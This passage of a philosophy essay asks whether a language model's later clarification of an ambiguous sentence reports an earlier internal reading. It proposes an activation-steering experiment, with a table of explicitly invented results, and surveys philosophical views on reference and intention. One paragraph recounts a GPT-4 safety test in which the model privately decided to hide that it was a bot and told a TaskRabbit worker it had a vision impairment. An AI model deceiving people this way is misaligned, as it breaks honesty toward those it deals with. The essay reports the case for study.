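5. **Change the internal state.** They alter the first model's stored states at the words "in a strong position" so that they favour the other reading, and then repeat the neutral question. The text doesn't change.

For the last step, the researchers need an activation pattern that distinguishes the readings, which they can get from pairs of paragraphs that end in the same sentence but whose earlier sentences make different readings clear. At the words "in a strong position", they subtract the average activations for one reading from those for the other. Before using this pattern to test clarifications, they should check that it also switches the continuations from one reading to the other. If it doesn't, it probably doesn't control how the model reads the phrase.

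*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) is a partial precedent for this step. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn and measured how this affected its answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, answering "Yes" to whether chess is a sport could affect whether the model then called it mainly a hobby. In all 22 models tested, removing a single pattern from the activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect. So a model's later answers can depend on the internal state left by an earlier answer. But in Armstrong's experiment the visible word also differed, whereas here only the internal state would differ.

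The table shows what the results might look like for different kinds of clarification. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | Report | Reconstruction, as any reader would | Reconstruction from the model's own habits | Stipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's answer matches most of its continuations | 88% | 64% | 80% | 52% |
| Second model's answer matches them | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
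| First model's answer switches when its state at the phrase changes | 75% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| It switches when researchers add an unrelated pattern of the same strength | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| It switches after a leading question | 10% | 30% | 20% | 90% |

In the report column, the first model scores 24 percentage points higher than the second (88% against 64%). With 200 paragraphs, the standard error of a rate of 64% is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200), or about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Changing the state at the phrase also switches 75% of answers, compared with 5% for the unrelated pattern. These results would suggest that the model's answers depend on how it read the phrase.

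A model that reconstructs its meaning as any reader would has no advantage over the second model, and changing its state at the phrase makes almost no difference to its answers. In the next column, the first model beats the second by 16 points, but its answers still hardly change with its state at the phrase, so the advantage comes from knowing what it usually means by such sentences. A purely behavioural test would mistake this advantage for privileged access.

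In the stipulation column, the model's answers match its continuations only about half the time and mostly follow the user's suggestion. The answer may still settle the meaning from then on if the model keeps to it. A model could also have both this column's 90% for leading questions and the report column's other results. It would then report its reading when asked neutrally but abandon it when the user suggested another, so users would get better clarifications by not suggesting an answer.

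#### Checking the result of the changed state

The added pattern might switch the model's answer by making the whole paragraph seem to be about the woman's career, without affecting how the model reads "in a strong position". To check, the researchers can ask the model what the paragraph is mainly about. They can also add the pattern at the user's question instead, as Lindsey did with "bread". If that switches as many answers, the model is probably following whichever idea is active when it replies.

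The change could also affect a new guess, because the model needs its stored states to interpret the words. The researchers could therefore follow the paragraph with a remark that favours one reading, such as "I'm updating her CV", and change the stored state at the phrase to favour the other. The answer looks more like a report if it still follows the state at the phrase, and more like a fresh inference if it follows the remark.

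As in the proposed test with Priya and Elena, the researchers should also remove the difference between the readings without replacing it, by setting that part of the activations to its average value, much as Armstrong did. If the first model's match with its original continuations fell from 88% to, say, 66%, close to the second model's 64%, then its ordinary answers would have depended on the removed state.

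Even then, the state might have formed only as the model wrote the last word of the phrase, too late to have affected the wording. The researchers could test this by adding the pattern at "She left the company", before the model writes the rest. If the reading guides the wording, adding the pattern should change how likely the model is to continue with "in a strong position" rather than, for example, "with no debts".

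Paragraphs whose continuations divide evenly between the readings are also useful, though the researchers would otherwise discard them. For these, the best answer may be that the model hadn't settled on either reading. The researchers could offer "neither in particular" as a third option and see whether the model chooses it more often for these paragraphs than for the others. A model that always names a reading would be failing to report its uncertainty, even if it did well on the rest of the test.

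The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives at the start of a conversation. Armstrong found that changing only the system prompt in one small Qwen model reversed how the model used the stored pattern from its earlier answer. A model might therefore report its earlier reading under one system prompt and reconstruct it under another.

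## Do language models have the intentions that reference is said to need?

Even if a model's answer depended on how it interpreted "in a strong position" when it wrote the phrase, a philosopher could still deny that the model meant anything. Those who do usually think that meaning requires intentions and that models have none. Their opponents reject one of these claims. Which one they reject affects how they can understand the model's later clarification, "I meant the company."

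### The argument from Sita's bat

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue roughly as follows:

1. When a sentence allows several interpretations, the speaker's intention determines which one is correct.
2. Language models don't have intentions of this kind.
3. So no interpretation of a model's ambiguous sentence is the correct one.

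Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes that the thing in the window is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means that. They expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her word meant the animal even though her listeners had good reason to understand it the other way. If Sita knew that the thing was one kind of bat or the other but couldn't tell which, it would be very odd for her to say the sentence. She could still pass on someone else's remark that a bat was stuck there without knowing which kind they meant, and her "bat" would then mean whatever theirs did.

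Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" seems to be Maya, wearing her own glasses. But if Sita can't see that far without her red glasses, "she" is more naturally Sita. Maya could also be wearing Sita's glasses. A person who writes this normally has one of these situations in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model writes it without any intention, there is no fact about which situation it describes.

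They extend the argument to every word. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean a car's storage space, so even the choice between varieties of English depends on the speaker. They conclude that everything models write is meaningless, like an ant's trail that happens to form English words in the sand. Readers give the text an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, which is often useful. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can, the user learns something true by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

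On this view, "I meant the company" is no more meaningful than the sentence it is supposed to explain. It is not a statement about a meaning, so it cannot be a report, a reconstruction or a stipulation. It may still lead the user to choose a different ersatz meaning for the earlier sentence. A model's admission that it had no particular reading in mind would be equally meaningless.

The numbered argument could succeed even if the wider conclusion is wrong. For example, a model's word "company" might refer to companies in the ordinary way even if nothing determined who or what the model was describing as being in a strong position.

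### Following the community's usage

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends largely on things outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. In their example, Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The name's history connects his word to Peano, since his one substantial belief fits Gödel better. Models learn from text whose words have such histories, so their "Peano" may also refer to Peano.

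A critic could reply that the speaker must also intend to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that Luke must intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because the person who fits them is Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker need only intend a word to refer to whatever it refers to in their community. This intention can be implicit, as it is in a child who uses names correctly but couldn't explain what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether models have this "lightweight" intention.

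Even if models have a general intention to follow their community's usage, that intention can't settle which of two readings is meant when the community allows both. English speakers use "bat" for both the animal and the equipment, so the intention fits either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly object that a general intention may determine which language someone is speaking, but resolving an ambiguity takes a more specific one. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves accept that a model trained on varied text may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

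The history of words helps even less with the sentence about the chief executive. On both readings, "she" and "the company" have the same referents and every word has an ordinary meaning. The readings differ only in how the words fit together. A model with only a lightweight intention could therefore write a meaningful sentence without selecting either reading. If it later said "I meant the company", the statement would be meaningful, but it would be a reconstruction or a stipulation rather than a report, unless something else in the model had selected the reading.

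### Design or grammar in place of intentions

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Steffen Koch argues that the way developers design models can replace the intention to follow earlier usage. He starts from Kripke's account, on which each speaker in a chain must intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Kripke added this condition because someone might hear "Napoleon" and give the name to a pet aardvark. People can break the chain in this way, so their intentions matter. Developers build models to continue the practices in their training text, and Koch thinks this secures the same continuity without intentions.

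In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green objects to an earlier version of this argument. Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as people, partly because a model can't see the red beach ball that a speaker describes. Koch replies that models only have to continue the same practices, and can do so by different means. This answers Green's objection but leaves another problem. If a user asks for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, a model will use the name for the aardvark. Since its design allows it to start a new use, something about the conversation has to determine which use it is following.

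Green prefers an explanation based on grammar. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as part of a language with a grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle in the shape of that sentence, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that the words they produce have their usual meanings.

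Koch answers that a phatic act itself requires an intention. A person whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't used the word, even if they know English well. Grammar also doesn't connect a name to anyone. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger turns out to have it, he hasn't referred to the stranger.

Neither account explains how a model selects one reading of an ambiguous name. Green discusses a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" for both the ancient philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A mention of the four causes would point to the philosopher, and a mention of Jackie Onassis to the magnate. Green accepts that without such clues there may be no fact of the matter, and notes that competent speakers can also be ambiguous without realising it. But a person who overlooks the ambiguity is usually thinking of one of the two men. The press officer who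 asked which ones were closed meant roads, even though she hadn't noticed that she might seem to mean shelters.

On either account, a model's clarification is a meaningful statement. If the context makes the referent clear, "I meant the philosopher" may correctly reconstruct what the name referred to. Otherwise, the model can only stipulate a referent. Koch and Green don't rely on models having intentions, so their accounts of reference give no reason to take "I meant" as a report of an intention.

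### Meaning by linguistic rules

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as a conflict between three claims, namely that chatbots produce meaningful language, that meaningful language requires communicative intentions, and that chatbots don't have such intentions. They reject the second claim, for people as well as chatbots.

In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by mistake. The sentence is false, and it is about rats, although the speaker never intended to use that word. Stone and Stojnić argue that the word a person uses depends on which entry in their mental vocabulary they select, whatever they intended. The selected entry can distinguish words that look the same, such as "racket" for a noise and "racket" for sports equipment. They think models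 learn a comparable distinction because training moves the activations for "racket" in different directions depending on whether words like "serve" or words like "din" occur nearby.

This suggests that Sita's "bat" may have meant the animal because she selected that word, whether or not she also had an intention about its meaning. The example then supports the idea that some fact about the speaker settles the reading, but it doesn't show that the fact is an intention, so the first premise has less support than it seemed to have.

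For pronouns, Stone and Stojnić rely on the rules of discourse that Stojnić had proposed for human speech. They apply these rules to the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They say people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, because the parallel structure makes Reagan the referent, and that people still hear it this way even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. The explanation may accurately report the speaker's thought without changing what the pronoun referred to. They admit that stressing "her" can make it refer to Thatcher, but they think this also changes the comparison that the sentence makes.

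The sentence about the chief executive is different because the rules allow two structures. In one, "in a strong position" describes the company, and in the other it describes her. The rules give each structure a meaning but don't determine which one a model has produced. Something in the process that produced the words must do that, and for a model the obvious candidate is its activations.

On Stone and Stojnić's view, then, a clarification can report what a sentence meant even if the model had no intention. If the model had produced the company structure, and its answer depended on the state that selected that structure, "the sentence meant that the company was in a strong position" would report something settled at the time. "I meant that" would be a stronger claim, because Stone and Stojnić distinguish what a chatbot's sentence means from anything the chatbot itself means. If the activations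 favoured neither structure, there would be no selection to report.

### Naming practices and later events

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also separates the meaning of words from the mind that produces them. He borrows one of his theories from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a *naming practice*, a shared body of information about its bearer. *Producers* deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information, while *consumers* only get it from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name it uses.

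The other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of words by the purposes they have served. Speakers and listeners keep using a word because it has been useful to both, and a new use is meaningful if this history helps explain why it occurs. Such a history doesn't help explain an ant's trail, but Grindrod argues that it does help explain a model's words, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used them. This could sometimes settle an ambiguity. If a model writes "bat" in a cricket report, the history of the word for the equipment explains why. But if the earlier words fit both the equipment and the animal, both histories may help explain it.

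Evans thought speakers must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly because different people can share a name. Grindrod considers a version of the theory without this condition and mentions Eliot Michaelson's *futurism* as one way to replace the condition. According to futurism, events after an utterance can determine what it referred to. A clarification could then make an earlier use of a name refer to one person rather than another. If this also applies to the sentence about the chief executive, "I meant the company" could be a stipulation that determines what the sentence referred to when it was written, as well as how to read it from now on.

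That would be awkward for anyone who had already acted on the sentence. Suppose a model outputs the instruction "Delete the backups of the accounts from 2019", and a user deletes every backup of the 2019 accounts. The model then outputs "I meant the backups made in 2019." If this settles what the instruction meant, the user broke it by doing something that was still permissible at the time. A futurist could avoid this by letting the user's action settle the meaning first, but then the clarification would come too late to settle it.

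Grindrod ends by favouring the view that an expression can have several meanings at once, one set by the speaker's intention and another by what is publicly available. Models may produce only the public kind. A reconstruction would then be a good clarification, because a competent reader can work out a public meaning. But when two readings are equally available to the public, a reconstruction still can't establish which one the sentence had.

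### Are a model's states too unlike intentions?

The second premise is that models don't have the required intentions. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita has an *implicit* intention to talk about the animal if a thought containing the concept of that animal, conscious or not, leads her to say "bat". A model's internal state would look similar to Sita's thought if it represented the company reading and helped produce the words, but they think nothing in a model can play the role her thought plays.

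One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the club. This is true only at the start, when the model looks up fixed numbers for each token. In later layers the numbers differ with the preceding words, and the study of ambiguous word pairs showed that models use these differences in their predictions. The argument therefore fails as a general claim, though the later numbers might still favour neither reading when the context fits both.

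Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would learn the same weights and give the same outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany meaning and not to meaning itself. An externalist can reply that the words in the two sets of training text have different histories and so refer to different things. The example challenges the claim that the model's state is about a company, but it doesn't show that a model can't distinguish two readings. If the English model's state favoured one structure over another, the English* model's identical state would too.

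Their third reason is that sampling can make a model give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses among ways to express the same belief. The objection is stronger for factual answers than for an ambiguous phrase. Sampling can't choose between two readings of identical tokens, so its randomness doesn't show that the model's state favours neither reading.

Stone and Stojnić have other reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to write replies that human raters prefer, which isn't the same as training them to convey a particular message. An intention also commits a person to a plan and narrows the options they consider later, whereas a system can choose the highest-scoring reply without committing to anything. Finally, a speaker in Grice's account tries to affect a particular listener's mind, while the ratings combine the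 preferences of many people.

These are good reasons not to assume that models have intentions, but they concern what developers rewarded, and training can produce mechanisms that nobody rewarded directly. Next-token training doesn't directly reward planning, yet Qwen3-14B selected "accountant" before writing "an". Experiments are needed to find out whether training has also produced commitments about what an ambiguous phrase means.

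### Determinate, stable and integrated

Millière and Buckner think communicative intentions are relatively determinate, stable over time, rationally consistent with the speaker's other intentions and beliefs, and often nested. For example, a philosophy professor giving a lecture may intend to explain a counterargument to utilitarianism as part of a larger intention to teach the students.

In 2024 Millière and Buckner judged that language models did not have the intentions that reference is said to need. The same model might give accurate facts about birds when told to respond as a bird scientist, and claim that birds are robots when told to respond as a conspiracy theorist. Its answers could also change when someone repeated the same prompt. They also thought models lacked the long-term planning that human speakers can do.

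Millière and Buckner did, however, mention one possible analogue of a communicative intention. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the freelance platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should hide this and make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had set the goal, but GPT-4 came up with the deception as a step towards it. Millière and Buckner called the case an anecdote and asked for controlled studies.

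Later work weakens part of their case. Experiments on planning and topic choice suggest that models sometimes settle on something before writing it, so their states can be more determinate than their varied answers imply. No published experiment seems to have shown that a model settles on one reading of its own ambiguous sentence before writing it. The bird example compares stability across different conversations, but an intention behind one phrase only has to last until the user asks about it. Within a conversation, a model can rebuild its earlier states from the same tokens, and many recent models also keep their reasoning. Models now carry out many-step tasks as agents, so the general claim that they can't plan or pursue goals over a long period is out of date.

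It is harder to show that a model's candidate intention is integrated with its other beliefs and goals. Armstrong found that a model's answer in an earlier turn can shape its answer to a related question, but the models in Wu's experiment often reversed their choices under pressure. If a model's reading of "in a strong position" affected the next sentence but not its advice about the company's shares, that reading would be a poor example of an intention. A useful test would change only the state behind the phrase and check whether the advice changed too.

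The criteria may also be too demanding for simple reference. A toddler who points at a biscuit and says "that one" knows which biscuit they want without having a nested plan for the conversation. If a model's state selects a reading but isn't an intention, "I meant the company" could at most report that reading. The answer could report an intention if it depends on a state that selects a reading and also meets the three criteria.

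### New names and interpretationism

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the view that models only pass on meaning that people created. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if the photocopier made the copy by accident. They call this meaning *derivative*, as opposed to the *basic* meaning of words written by someone with beliefs, desires and intentions. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama", the result is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from human text.

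Derivative meaning doesn't settle an ambiguity in a new sentence. A photocopy of an ambiguous sentence can inherit the reading its author intended, but no earlier author wrote the model's paragraph about the chief executive. The model's words may inherit both possible readings without a choice between them. A later "I meant the company" would also have derivative meaning, but it would have no intention to report. At best, it would reconstruct how people usually use sentences like the ambiguous one.

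Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have defended. Models seem able to refer to things with names that nobody has used before. In their example, as Stone and Stojnić describe it, GPT-4 had to give a real historical figure a new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had played a critical role in the French Revolution and been involved in the Committee of Public Safety. The description fits Robespierre, but the name can't have inherited him as its referent from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald think the case would be easier to explain if GPT-4 had beliefs, desires and intentions.

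Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a human friend who plays the same game. The friend is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and gives a description that fits Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić argue that the text is about Robespierre, so the facts in the description can determine the referent without an intention. If they are right, the game with GPT-4 doesn't prove that it had one. But the friend could truthfully say "I meant Barras", so the example leaves open whether GPT-4 could have meant anyone.

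Lederman and Mahowald connect new names to intentions through *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Without assuming that the view is true, they argue that anyone who gives it some credence should treat the new names as evidence that models have intentions.

How much the evidence matters depends on that credence. Take someone who gives interpretationism a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, they think there is a 40% chance that models have intentions, and if it is false, a 5% chance. Their overall probability is:

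0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155

If the new names raise the 40% to 80% and change nothing else, the total becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. These invented numbers show how the evidence can raise the total without persuading a sceptic about interpretationism.

Interpretationism also changes what makes a clarification true. If a model later praises the firm's finances, recommends its shares and writes "I meant the company", the company reading may make the best sense of everything it did. The clarification would then be true even if the model had worked it out from the transcript. In that case, it would correctly reconstruct the intention but not report it, because it didn't depend on the earlier state. If the model's behaviour fitted both readings equally well, there would be no fact about which one it meant.

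Interpretationism may seem to make intentions too easy to acquire. If a chatbot makes up an object at the end of Twenty Questions and the object fits its earlier answers, it would seem to have had that object in mind all along. An interpretationist can avoid this result by also counting what the chatbot would have done. If regenerating the last reply produces a different object, the assumption that the chatbot had the first one in mind no longer explains its behaviour well.

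### Whose intention is it?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. People can then say that the character believes or intends something without claiming that the underlying model does. At any point, many versions of the character may fit the conversation so far. In the paragraph about the chief executive, one version might mean the company and another the woman. A later answer rules out some versions. If nothing earlier favoured either version, the answer is a stipulation about the character, even when the character presents it as a memory.

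Describing a model as role-playing doesn't settle whether its later clarifications report an intention. The sceptic can accept the description, since an actor who says "I meant Juliet" on stage isn't reporting a private intention. But a role can influence what the performer does, as when someone playing a careful accountant chooses every instruction to suit a particular set of records. If a model's portrayal of the assistant likewise included a settled reading that guided its words, its later clarification could report that reading.

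The answer also depends on what "the model" refers to. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, and it can produce the same ambiguous sentence after a discussion of profits in one and a list of job offers in another. The weights alone therefore can't contain the specific intention behind each sentence. They might contain a standing tendency to use words in their usual ways, which is closer to Kripke's general intention to use "Jones" for Jones.

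A specific intention is more likely to be found in a particular conversation, because the weights and the transcript together produce the state behind the sentence. A user can copy the conversation after the model's ambiguous sentence and ask "Which did you mean?" in both copies. If the model answers "the company" in one and "the woman" in the other, the answers can't both correctly report one settled reading, since the copies have the same history up to the question. Both answers could instead be stipulations, each settling the meaning for its own conversation.

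If the software switches to another model, the assistant may keep its name and manner. If we treat the character as the speaker, the new model can naturally say "I meant" about the old model's sentence, just as a new actor can take over a part. But the new model still has no access to the internal state that produced that sentence.

Developers are usually poor candidates for the speaker. A bank's staff may decide what its form letters should tell customers, but as Stone and Stojnić point out, no designer decides what a chatbot's "that" should refer to in a particular reply. A user can be a better candidate. If she puts the model's paragraph in the company newsletter under her own name, readers will ask her what it meant, and she can truthfully answer "I meant the company" if that is how she understood the sentence when she approved it, whatever was happening in the model when it wrote the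 words.
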